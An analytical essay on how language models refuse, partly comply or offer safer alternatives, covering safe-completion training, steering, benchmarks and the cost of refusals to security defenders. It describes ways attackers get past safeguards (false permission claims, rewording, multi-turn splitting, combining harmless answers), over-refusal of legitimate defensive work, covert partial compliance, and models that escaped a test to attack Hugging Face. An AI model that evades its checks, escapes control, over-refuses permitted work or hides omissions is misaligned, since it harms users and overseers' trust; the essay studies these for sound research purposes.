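OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, including o3, learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the intent they inferred from the prompt. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how much this could depend on wording. In its example, o3 received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It answered the more matter-of-fact version in full and flatly refused the one that sounded slightly more sinister.

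Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, focuses on whether the answer is safe. When GPT-5 got the more drily worded version of the question, it withheld the specifications, pointed the user to professional standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the equipment supplier.

The training has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples. To make an example, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a safety-related prompt and the company's written policy on that type of request, then tells it to consult the policy and write out its reasoning before answering. A second model, also given the policy, filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the original prompt, the reasoning and the answer, leaving out the policy. Because the reasoning refers to the policy, the new model learns to apply it without having it in the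 prompt.

The examples teach the model three kinds of reply. It answers harmless requests directly. If the policy restricts a subject but doesn't ban it, the model gives general guidance without working instructions. If it can't safely give even partial help, it declines, briefly says why and suggests something else. In one example, a user asks about taking earbuds from a shop without paying, and the model refuses, mentions the legal consequences and advises saving up for a pair.

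The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to safety-related prompts, reward models score them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The score for reply *i* is

*r*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ · *s*ᵢ

where *h*ᵢ is helpfulness and *s*ᵢ is safety, both between 0 and 1. A reply that follows the policy completely has a safety score of 1, a severe violation has a score of 0, and minor violations fall in between. A reply can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining the refusal well and offering relevant alternatives.

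With some invented values, the scores might look like this:

| Reply | Helpfulness (*h*) | Safety (*s*) | Reward (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with good alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Full answer with a minor violation | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Full answer with a severe violation | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Multiplying the two scores prevents helpfulness from making up for a severe violation. If the formula added them, a helpful but harmful answer (1 + 0) would score the same as a safe but useless one (0 + 1). But multiplication doesn't make safety an absolute limit. In the table, the full answer with a minor violation still scores higher than the refusal with good alternatives. So whether the model learns to stay within the rules depends partly on how sharply the safety score drops for small violations.

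OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. The test used to be whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and is now whether the reply would "materially lower the barrier" to harm, for instance through step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting. The new policy allows a broad overview of how thieves steal cars, but not a detailed method.

Intent still matters only when a user openly states a harmful aim. The model should then refuse even general information that it would give to someone else. A user who hides that aim can still get the general information, but the restrictions on detail should apply whatever story the user tells, which in principle makes a pretext less useful.

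### What the training changed

OpenAI compared refusal training with safe completion in two ways. A controlled experiment used two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. The other compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. This comparison is closer to what users experienced, but GPT-5 was also newer and more capable, so its results can't be attributed entirely to safe completion.

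The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, and each model answered every prompt four times. An AI grader judged whether each reply was safe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4. In the controlled experiment, safe completion improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on harmless and malicious ones. GPT-5 was safer than o3 on all three types of prompt, with gains of 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

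In the controlled experiment, helpfulness scores rose only slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts, but by more than a full point on malicious ones. Most of the gain on malicious prompts probably reflects the scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1, safety education 2 and a helpful alternative 3. A model that stops giving bare refusals will gain about a point even if it reveals nothing dangerous.

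Yuan and colleagues also had three to five people compare each pair of replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy and had to use their own judgement.

| Comparison | Training | Replies rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled experiment | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| Released models | Refusal (o3) | 85% | 32% |
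| Released models | Safe completion (GPT-5) | 90% | 56% |

The helpfulness figures don't add up to 100% because some comparisons were ties. The share of replies that reviewers considered clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled experiment and by half from o3 to GPT-5. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when they weighed helpfulness and safety together.

The remaining failures tended to be less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. Both percentages are shares of each model's unsafe replies, not of all its replies.

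In the controlled experiment, however, safe completion did slightly worse than refusal training on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, the category that includes cybercrime. Yuan and colleagues say the extra failures were probably of low severity. The category also covers many things besides hacking, so the result doesn't show how safe completion affects responses to requests for malicious code.

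### Later models and outside tests

OpenAI still uses the approach. The main safety measure in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within policy. The name is slightly misleading because a bare refusal would also count, so the rate doesn't measure how often the model offers something useful instead. OpenAI tests separately for needless refusals and reports that Astra improved on both measures compared with GPT-5.6.

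Safe completion reduces the need to guess intent from a single prompt, but Astra's training also brings back some judgement about the user. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from people whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk.

Outside tests of safe completion have produced less favorable results than OpenAI's. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) tested models that handle both images and text. The GPT-5 family gave safe completions more often than any other family, but only 7.9% of the time on average.

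In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote harmless, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks and gave them to 20 models. GPT-5.4 had the best average score for combined safety and helpfulness, but it was only 0.56 out of 1. The average for all the models was 0.42.

They then sorted the replies to the dual-use prompts by type. Outright refusals were very rare. The grader judged replies unsafe 58% of the time when the model gave general advice on the original topic, 52% when it answered directly, and 19% when it turned the request into a safer task and helped with that.

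This suggests that leaving out the steps is not enough to make an answer safe, since a general explanation can still reveal where a system is weak. In the login page example, building a practice page would probably be safer than explaining how attackers get into real ones. The result doesn't prove that vague answers are more dangerous than direct ones, because the models may have given general advice mainly on the riskiest prompts.

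The models were also inconsistent. Uppaal and colleagues wrote five versions of each dual-use prompt with the same meaning, and in a quarter of cases a model replied safely to some versions and unsafely to others. When asked what kind of reply would be appropriate for a prompt it had answered unsafely, GPT-5.4 often identified limited help or a refusal.

The exact percentages deserve some caution because they were graded by another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On dual-use prompts, its harm ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.78 points on a 0-to-3 scale, compared with 0.56 points between individual human raters and the average of the others.

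### Steering a model towards alternatives

Safe-completion training requires retraining the model, whereas *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) alters the model's internal activity while it writes. This method, called activation steering, relies on the finding that some behaviours correspond roughly to directions in the long lists of numbers that a model computes for each token (a word or part of a word). Adding a small amount of one of these directions to the numbers makes the corresponding behaviour more likely.

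The method uses a refusal direction and an alternative direction. The researchers find the refusal direction by subtracting the model's average activity on harmful prompts it answers from its average activity on harmful prompts it refuses. To find the alternative direction, they have the model refuse the same requests in two styles, one with a reason and a safe suggestion and one without, and take the difference. They then remove any part of the alternative direction that overlaps with the refusal direction.

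When a new prompt arrives, the method first checks whether the model's activity already points towards refusal. If it doesn't, the model answers normally. Otherwise, the method changes the activity *h* at each token *i* to

*h*′ = *h* + λ_ref(*i*) · *v*_ref + λ_alt(*i*) · *v*_alt

where *v*_ref and *v*_alt are the two directions, and the λ values control how strongly each one applies. The refusal strength starts high and shrinks towards zero as the reply gets longer, while the alternative strength grows. The model should therefore begin by declining and then move on to an explanation or a safer suggestion.

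Steering Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, raised the share of replies to harmful requests that contained a safe alternative from 22.4% to 61.1%. But the share of alternatives that leaked something harmful also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. Because the steered model offered alternatives about three times as often, the share of all replies with a harmful alternative rose from about 2% to about 13%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful the leaks are, and a provider might reasonably prefer the original model's terse replies.

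Steering with the alternative direction alone gave a higher leakage rate, 24.9%, so beginning with a refusal seems to help. On Qwen2.5-7B, which already offered safe alternatives 84.3% of the time, steering made little difference. The method hardly affected either model's scores on ordinary tasks such as mathematics. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting a refusal afterwards may produce better replies, though it takes an extra step.

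### How models word their refusals

Many models offer alternatives without steering. *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, from August 2026, classifies how 16 models replied to 200 harmful chat prompts. It records whether each model complied, what reason it gave for refusing and how it worded the refusal.

The models declined 77% of the time. In 70% of these refusals they gave an ethical reason, such as the harm or illegality of the request, and in 23% they gave no reason. They cited their own rules in 6% and a lack of ability in 1%. In 55% of refusals the model offered to help with something else, and in 39% it provided something else, such as safer information, though one reply could do both.

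The difference between offering an alternative and providing one is especially important for coding agents. If an agent says "I can help you secure your own server instead," the user has to send another message to get that help, while an agent that has already written a script to check the server's settings has saved them some work. The study doesn't assess the quality of the alternatives, and its AI judge matched human labels only 83% of the time on whether a model had provided one.

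Refusals have also become less apologetic. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to 0–4%. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* warns that moral criticism without an apology can shame or provoke users, although it didn't test how users react. Telling a penetration tester with a signed contract that the request is unethical would be irritating and wrong. "I can't confirm that the owner agreed" would be more accurate and would show the tester what to provide.

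### Which refusals people prefer

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,840 ratings from 480 users. Each user read eight exchanges while imagining either a harmless or a malicious reason for the question. The chatbot either complied fully or used one of four kinds of refusal: a direct no, a no with reasons, an offer of related information, or "partial compliance" (a general answer that left out anything the user could act on).

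Participants liked full compliance best, even when they were playing someone with bad intentions. Among the refusals, they liked partial compliance best and direct refusal least, with explanations and offers of related information in between. Partial compliance lowered ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as direct refusal did. Ratings depended heavily on whether participants got the kind of reply they expected, and the user's imagined motive made little difference overall.

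The nine models in the study rarely used partial compliance, which may be partly due to how developers train them. Many developers use reward models to score replies during training, and those the study tested often ranked partial compliance below every other kind of refusal.

Partial compliance, the most popular form of refusal, may not be the safest. It resembles the general advice that *OpenSafeIntent* often judged unsafe, while switching to a different task, the safer approach, is closer to redirection, which participants liked less. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Zheng and colleagues used neutrally worded questions and checked that none of the replies contained harmful content. Their participants also rated prepared answers to someone else's problem, and a user who urgently needs working code may be less satisfied with a pleasant but vague reply.

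Partial compliance has another drawback for coding. As Zheng and colleagues define it, the reply looks cooperative but doesn't disclose that the model is holding something back. In a chat, the worst result may be an unhelpful paragraph. But if a developer asks for a tool that checks a server for weaknesses and the agent quietly leaves out half the checks, the developer may conclude the server is safe. If a coding agent does only part of a task, it should say which part it left out.

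### From chat to agents

Safe completion works best when the harm comes from the output itself. A model can make a weapon recipe safer by removing the details, but whether a server scan is harmful depends on the owner's permission, which a coding agent usually can't check.

An agent also has to keep to its alternative after offering it. An agent that promises read-only checks may then run dozens of commands, any of which could change something, whereas a chatbot that gives general advice is finished once it sends the message. OpenAI now has separate tests of "agentic safe completions" that cover the model's actions as well as its final response, and it reports that Astra does better on them than GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests use difficult examples based on real conversations, so they don't show how often either model fails in ordinary use.

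An experiment with GPT-5 suggests that good behaviour in chat may not carry over to agent tasks on its own. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o on harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Neither model refused any of them, even though GPT-5 had been through safe-completion training. GPT-4o's average harm score was 0.31, where 1 is the worst possible, so the lack of refusals doesn't mean that the models completed every task.

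The researchers then added a step in which the models considered safety before acting, and a tool they could call to refuse. With these changes, both models refused more than 90% of the harmful tasks, and GPT-4o's harm score fell to 0.07. But GPT-4o also refused 19% of the harmless tasks and GPT-5 refused 24%, up from zero for both. The tool didn't give the models an explicit way to offer a smaller or safer task instead, which might have prevented some of these refusals.

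## When does an offered alternative help the wrong person?

An agent that offers an alternative usually can't tell whether it is talking to a tester or an attacker. The argument for offering one anyway assumes that most people who ask are honest, that partial help is useful to them, and that it gives an attacker little. The last assumption is the weakest, because an alternative can contain the harmful part, combine with other help, or show a liar what to say next.

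### The case for alternatives

Nobody outside the AI companies knows what share of refused requests come from honest people. Honest users surely outnumber attackers among everyone who asks about security, but perhaps not among people who ask for ransomware. The case for offering alternatives is therefore strongest for dual-use requests, such as a request to test a login page.

There is some evidence that partial help is useful. Uppaal and colleagues looked at tasks where a model replied safely to both the harmless and the dual-use version, and found that the dual-use replies were only 0.04 less helpful on a scale from 0 to 1. A careful answer to an ambiguous request can therefore be almost as helpful as the answer to a plainly harmless one. These may have been the easier tasks, though, because the comparison excludes every case where either reply was unsafe.

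Vague help is less useful. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how to reduce over-refusal, instructed human raters to count a reply as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core information. By that standard, a tester who asks whether a login page can withstand password guessing and gets a list of good defences has been refused.

A bare refusal may also drive honest people away. In the survey by Zheng and colleagues, bare refusals lowered participants' willingness to use the chatbot again more than any other kind of refusal did. An honest user who leaves may end up with a model that has weaker safeguards. But participants who imagined a malicious motive reacted even worse to refusals than those who imagined an innocent one. If real attackers react the same way, bare refusals drive them away too, which favours bare refusals if the attackers then give up.

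### Weighing the benefit against the harm

A simple calculation shows how much harm an alternative can contain before it becomes worse than refusing. Let *m* be the share of requesters who are malicious, *B* the benefit of full help to an honest user, and *H* the harm that full help does through a malicious one. If an alternative keeps a fraction *b* of the benefit and a fraction *h* of the harm, its average value per request is

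*V* = (1 − *m*) × *b* × *B* − *m* × *h* × *H*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of requesters are malicious, and that full help produces 1 unit of benefit when given to an honest user and 100 units of harm when given to a malicious one.

| Reply | Benefit kept | Harm kept | Value per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full help | 100% | 100% | −1.02 |
| Refusal | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Careful alternative | 60% | 5% | +0.49 |
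| Leaky alternative | 60% | 40% | −0.21 |

Honest users like both alternatives equally, but the careful one is better than refusing and the leaky one is worse. An alternative breaks even with refusing when the benefit to honest users (0.98 × 0.6 = 0.588) equals the harm done through malicious ones (0.02 × 100 × *h* = 2*h*), which happens when *h* is about 29%.

That threshold depends heavily on the share of requesters who are malicious. If 10% were malicious, the alternative could keep only about 5% of the harm before refusing became better. If only 0.5% were, even full help would score about +0.5, better than refusing but slightly worse than the careful alternative's +0.57. The threshold is also lower for a vague answer than for a useful one. With 2% malicious requesters, an alternative that kept only 20% of the benefit would break even at about 10% of the harm.

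The calculation also scores every refusal as zero. If it counted the harm of leaving a real weakness unrepaired, some refusals would score below zero, and alternatives would look better by comparison.

### When attackers have other tools

So far the calculation blames the agent for everything the attacker does with its help. But an attacker who could do the same damage with another tool has gained nothing. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, define uplift on a set of harmful tasks as

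Δ = *r*(attack) − *r*(weak)

*r*(attack) is the share of tasks someone can complete by misusing a strong model with safeguards, and *r*(weak) is the share a weaker model without safeguards completes when asked directly. Only the amount by which *r*(attack) exceeds *r*(weak) counts against the strong model.

In the invented example, this means multiplying the harm by the share that is uplift:

| Reply | All harm is uplift | Half is uplift | A fifth is uplift |
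|---|---|---|---|
| Full help | −1.02 | −0.02 | +0.58 |
| Leaky alternative | −0.21 | +0.19 | +0.43 |
| Careful alternative | +0.49 | +0.54 | +0.57 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If attackers could do half the damage anyway, even the leaky alternative is better than refusing. But if they could do four-fifths of it anyway, full help does slightly better than the careful alternative, and there is no longer a reason to withhold anything. Anyone who defends alternatives on the grounds that attackers have other tools therefore needs to explain why those tools justify partial help but not full help.

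How much a reply adds to what an attacker could already do varies from one request to the next. Brown and colleagues found that internet searches and weak models without safeguards were enough for most tasks in existing safety tests. To get harder ones, they generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept only those that safety-trained models refused, weak models got wrong and strong models could answer. Only 50 biology questions remained, along with some on cybersecurity. The results show that a reply can break a safety rule without giving an attacker anything new, but they don't measure how rare dangerous requests are, because candidates could fail for several reasons.

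Uplift also depends on the attacker. In the logs that Talos analysed, the user who wanted to attack Telegram apps switched to an uncensored model and succeeded, so the first model's help would have added little except speed. The user who wanted a denial-of-service tool couldn't repair the code and relied on the agent for every fix, so even partial help with a repair could have supplied most of what they lacked.

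In the table, other tools reduce the uplift from every reply by the same proportion. This assumption may understate the harm from offering an alternative. A weak model might fail at a task on its own but succeed once a stronger model has supplied the difficult part, in which case a small piece of help would account for most of the harm.

### When the alternative contains the harmful part

Alternatives often contain unsafe material. Uppaal and colleagues found that 58% of replies giving general advice and 19% of those offering a safer task were unsafe. These rates don't measure how much harm each reply would do, but they can serve as pessimistic estimates of *h*. If every unsafe reply did as much harm as full help, and both alternatives kept 60% of the benefit, general advice would score −0.57 in the invented example and a safer task +0.22. General advice would score higher than refusing if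 its unsafe replies did, on average, less than about half the harm of full help.

Models were less likely to stay safe across all three versions of a task when users asked for explanation or troubleshooting than when they asked for a plan or procedure. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that explaining why something fails can be dangerous even without any instructions. This is worrying for coding agents, which spend much of their time working out why things fail. However, the tests used single text prompts, and cybersecurity was only one of seven subjects.

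The steering method from Kwon and colleagues increased leakage, but another method they tested, SafeSwitch, cut the share of unsafe alternatives on Qwen2.5-7B from 6.1% to 3.7% while slightly increasing the number of alternatives. A model can therefore offer more alternatives without leaking more. However, SafeSwitch also lowered the model's compliance from 96.8% to 74.4% on harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

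A partial answer can leak very little or everything the user asked for. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 18 leading models on biology prompts. Nine of them refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partly helped with at least 10%. The partial replies ranged from a pointer towards harmless information to a full laboratory protocol with a disclaimer. The study did not measure uplift, which can hardly be inferred from the number of partial replies because both kinds counted as partial help.

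OpenAI has better evidence about severity. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, an AI grader rated most of GPT-5's unsafe replies about biological risks as low severity, and only 3.7% as capable of leading to high harm. It isn't clear whether the same would be true of code, where one working function can matter more than pages of explanation.

### Why partial code is hard to grade

*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) counts a reply as harmful help if it contains a usable code fragment, even if the reply also includes a refusal. *WildSEEK* (2026) goes further and fails any reply that leaves a malicious user measurably closer to their goal. Pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-ordinary language) can fail even if nobody could run it.

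These rules catch harm that a search for refusal phrases would miss, but they are too coarse to give a value for *h*. Under the *WildSEEK* rules, an instructive outline and a finished exploit both score 0. MalwareBench comes closer to giving a value because, according to Young and Moody, it grades replies on four levels, from irrelevant to fully realized malicious code. But a reply in the middle of that scale might save an attacker five minutes or a month, depending on what is missing and how well the attacker can program.

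An agent's alternatives raise further problems because they concern a particular target. General advice about weak login pages gives an attacker little help because it is easy to find elsewhere. But in the Talos logs, a model offered a read-only check that would show a dishonest bounty hunter whether a live site was open to attack, which they could not learn from a search engine.

A harmless version of a task can have a similar flaw. If the agent builds a practice login page and a program to test it, the program may also work against real sites. Moving the task to a safe target makes the first run safe but does not limit what the user can do with the code later. The agent could instead check the page's settings for a limit on login attempts, which would answer much of the tester's question without producing an attack tool.

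No published study seems to measure how much a coding agent's alternatives help someone carry out an attack. Such a study would be feasible because researchers can test whether code works in a sealed environment. They could give comparable groups of participants no help, a bare refusal, an alternative or full help, and compare how many in each group finished the task. If 10% succeeded without help, 15% with the alternative and 60% with full help, the alternative would provide a tenth of the uplift that full help does (5 percentage points versus 50). Until someone runs such a test, any claim that coding alternatives are safe enough rests on evidence from chatbots.

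### When harmless pieces add up

An alternative that is harmless by itself can still contribute to something dangerous. On the 50 biology questions that Brown and colleagues kept, GPT-5 gave the right answer about 1% of the time when asked directly, but an attacker who combined its replies to harmless-looking questions could answer about half correctly. The questions were multiple choice, so some of those answers would have been right by luck. The result is also about knowledge, not working code.

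This objection to alternatives is weaker than it first appears, because a bare refusal would not have helped. Agents don't refuse requests that look harmless. To stop someone from combining the answers to such requests, an agent would have to refuse many people who wanted only one of those answers. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proves that any guaranteed limit on what an attacker can infer from a model's answers also makes the model less useful to honest users.

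The objection is stronger when the agent has already refused something in the same conversation, because it then has reason to suspect the user and can see what help it has already given. An agent that declines to attack a site, then explains the site's likely weakness, then helps debug the user's own attempt will have done much of the work of the attack, even though it may never write a plainly malicious program. It needs to judge each new alternative together with the earlier ones.

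Persistent attackers are more likely to get harmful help. Uppaal and colleagues tested five wordings of each dual-use request, and in 47% of cases at least one got an unsafe reply. An honest user will usually stop at the first useful answer, while an attacker can keep rewording the request until an agent gives an unsafe one. The attacker on the hijacked server, for instance, eventually obtained the list of ways to profit from stolen data that the agents had at first withheld. For a determined attacker, *h* is therefore higher than tests of single replies suggest.

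In *MOCHA* (2025), spreading malicious coding requests over several turns lowered refusal rates by 45 percentage points for GPT-4o and 37.5 points for Claude 3 Haiku. Both models are old, and a model trained further on similar conversations became better at telling malicious requests from harmless ones. *MOCHA* reports how often models refused, but not how much each partial answer helped. Nobody seems to have measured how the harm from an agent's alternatives accumulates over a long coding session.

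### How much should a refusal explain?

Explaining a refusal can show a dishonest user what false claim to add. This seems to have happened in the Talos logs, where a user sending bulk email claimed that the recipients were former members only after the model had objected that they had never signed up. The user might have thought of the story anyway.

The explanation reveals more than a bare refusal would have, but perhaps little that most attackers couldn't guess. Attackers already use claims of ownership, permission and coursework without being prompted. An honest tester, however, may have a signed contract and not know to show it to the agent, so the explanation can save them a lot of time.

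The main weakness in the mailer's case was that the model accepted the new claim without evidence. Revealing that a claim is missing does little harm if the agent won't change its decision based on an unverified claim. An agent that will is vulnerable to anyone who tries a few stories, even if it never explains its refusals. The risk of explaining a refusal therefore depends on the model, and *CyberDualEval* found that stated reasons made some models more willing to help and others less.

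*SpecEval* (2025) quotes guidance, apparently OpenAI's, that refusals should typically be one sentence with a brief apology and no preaching. In the paper's example, where a user asked for a phishing message, GPT-4.1's one-line refusal passed, while longer replies from Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2 failed because they were judgemental. OpenAI has since trained its models to include a short reason and an alternative when they refuse.

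A refusal's length is a poor guide to how much it reveals. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its own. An attacker or a tester can learn what would change the agent's decision from one sentence about missing permission, but not from a paragraph about why hacking is wrong.

Reasons may also improve the model's own decisions. *Refuse without Refusal* compared safety training on stock refusal sentences with training on the reasons for refusing. Models trained on reasons alone refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous. This supports teaching models to reason about refusals, whether or not they show the user every detail.

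For the login page, the agent could reasonably explain that it can't confirm the owner's permission and name the kind of evidence it could check. It wouldn't need to say which word or detail made the request suspicious, since an honest tester gains little from knowing that and a dishonest one could remove it. If the agent can't check any evidence, it should say so and offer the narrower task, because inviting the user to claim permission only rewards people willing to lie.

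Nobody seems to have tested whether explaining refusals leads to more convincing lies. An AI company could find out by randomly varying how much explanation its refusals include, then comparing how often users return with a new claim and how often the agent then complies.

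## What do refusals cost legitimate security work?

Defenders whose legitimate requests are refused have to reword them, find another model or do the work by hand, possibly during an attack. The best figures on how often this happens come from a student competition, and the best-known cases come from two companies attacked in 2026. Good evidence shows that models refuse defenders' requests, sometimes at bad moments, but there is very little evidence on how much damage results.

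### A competition where every request was legitimate

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of students defend live systems against professional attackers. The organizers authorize all of this, so refusing to help a team defend its systems is an error. *Defensive Refusal Bias*, a March 2026 study by researchers at the data company Scale AI, examines 2,390 conversations from the competition, each with one prompt and one reply. The models refused in 291 of them.

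| Conversations | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.6% |
| Prompt contains attack-related words | 30.5% |
| Prompt contains none | 11.2% |
| Prompt states authorization | 21.8% |
| Prompt does not | 11.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
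| Log analysis | 0% |

The eleven attack-related words, which include "exploit" and "payload", are hard for defenders to avoid when they discuss an attack. The models refused prompts containing at least one of these words at 2.72 times the rate of other prompts. The study calls the two groups of prompts "semantically equivalent", but it seems to have compared different prompts rather than two versions of the same prompt, so students who wrote "exploit" may also have been asking for riskier things.

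The words also explain fewer of the refusals than the headline ratio suggests. If *p* is the share of prompts that contained one, then

12.2 = 30.5 × *p* + 11.2 × (1 − *p*)

which makes *p* about 5%. That is roughly 120 prompts and 37 refusals, so nearly nine in ten refusals went to prompts with no word from the list.

To look for other factors behind the refusals, the researchers trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models had refused. They scored each classifier by the probability that it would rank a random refused prompt above a random answered one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A classifier that used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) scored 0.827. One that was given only whether the prompt contained attack-related words or a claim of authorization scored 0.572. Refused prompts also tended to have other refused prompts among those closest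 to them in meaning.

The researchers conclude that models react more to a request's general resemblance to harmful material than to particular words. That seems plausible and would explain why rewording alone doesn't always help. But the words score low partly because a feature that appears in 5% of prompts cannot predict many refusals, however strong its effect.

System hardening, which means changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack, had the highest refusal rate of any task. This is odd, since hardening is among the most clearly defensive kinds of computer work.

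### Why the true rate is probably lower

Part of the explanation may be that the study counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of a set of stock phrases. Some of these phrases are ordinary refusals, but others are warnings, such as "potentially malicious". A complete and useful analysis of a suspicious file could easily contain those words and be counted as a refusal. This could inflate the refusal rates for malware analysis and for prompts with attack-related words in particular.

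Three authors checked 200 replies by hand. The automated search had counted half of them as refusals, but the authors, by majority vote, counted 35%. The paper therefore treats its refusal rates as upper bounds. Reducing the overall rate by the same proportion would give about 8.5%, but this is a rough guess because refusals were far more common in the checked replies than in the full collection.

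Even an exact refusal rate would not show how much refusals hindered the teams, because a student who got a refusal may have reworded the question and had an answer a minute later. The researchers planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no result.

The paper argues that refusals will matter more as defenders hand work to agents, since a person can rephrase a question but an agent may fail and still report that it has finished. In one of its examples, an agent detects an intrusion, analyses the malware and then hardens the system. The study's refusal rates were 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for system hardening, so if refusals were independent, the agent would get through both steps without a refusal only 37% of the time. This estimate is pessimistic, because the rates are probably too high and developers can build an agent to retry or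 to consult a second model. The study also tested only chat models from 2024, not agents. Still, the chance of a refusal grows with each step, so a rate that is only annoying in a chat can become a serious obstacle in a long job.

### Why stating permission seemed to backfire

Students who mentioned their authorization were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for those who didn't. Yet the attackers in the recovered logs falsely claimed authorization and usually got help.

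These results conflict less than they seem to. A refusal rate of 21.8% means almost four in five prompts that claimed permission still got an answer. An attacker would reasonably conclude from this that claiming permission works, especially if they can freely try again. The attackers' logs also rarely include the same request without the claim, and they omit most attackers who gave up early.

Differences between models probably explain much of what remains. The hijacked-server attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, both much newer than any model in the competition study. In *CyberDualEval*, the same explanations made GPT-5.6 Terra more likely to help with risky tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 less likely to help with legitimate ones, so changing the model can reverse the effect.

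The study also counted phrases as mild as "our network" as signs of authorization, whereas attackers often told a fuller story about a contract or an approved test. To isolate the effect of the claim, the researchers had prompts rewritten without it, and the refusal rate on those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is some evidence that the claim itself can provoke a refusal. But only about 6% of the prompts contained a claim, so the drop amounts to around a dozen refusals. The researchers describe rewriting the prompts that models had refused, and some of those might have succeeded on a second try without changes. In the one example they print, the rewritten prompt still mentions a cybersecurity challenge.

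The study's most striking figure is a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both an attack-related word and a claim of authorization. This is even weaker evidence, because the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such prompts.

Where a claim appears may also matter. A student's claim appeared in the same message as the sensitive request, whereas an attacker might put one in an instruction file or at the start of a long session, dozens of ordinary-looking steps before anything alarming. No study seems to have varied the position of a claim while keeping the model and the task the same.

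*Defensive Refusal Bias* offers two possible reasons for the effect. A justification may signal to the model that the request is sensitive, or the model may have learned to treat such claims as suspect because attackers often make them falsely. If the second reason is right, attackers' false claims are making models less helpful to honest defenders.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of its systems and stole credentials. The company then wanted to use AI to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

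Hugging Face first tried leading models through their providers' commercial services. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face complained that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's, and Onyx Digital Intelligence's *When the Defenders Got Locked Out*, an article drafted with Claude, names them as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face's description sounds more like policy blocks from separate filters than refusals by the models, although most coverage calls the episode a refusal.

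Hugging Face does not report regaining access to those models. It did the analysis with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI whose weights anyone can download. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and because Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, it did not have to send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), an essay published by Talos, says the switch delayed the response, but Hugging Face doesn't say by how much. The blocks probably didn't prolong the break-in itself, since SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) describes the log analysis as part of a response in which the company had cut off the attacker. Speed still mattered because the analysis would show which credentials the intruder had touched. According to Onyx Digital Intelligence, Hugging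 Face also lost time for a reason unrelated to AI providers. Its detection system recognized the attack but did not wake the on-call staff.

The attackers in this case were OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a test in which OpenAI had deliberately reduced their refusals and left off its usual filters. No criminal had persuaded a model to help or looked for a less restricted one. This makes the case an unusual example of safeguards restraining defenders but not attackers, though people often cite it as proof that they do.

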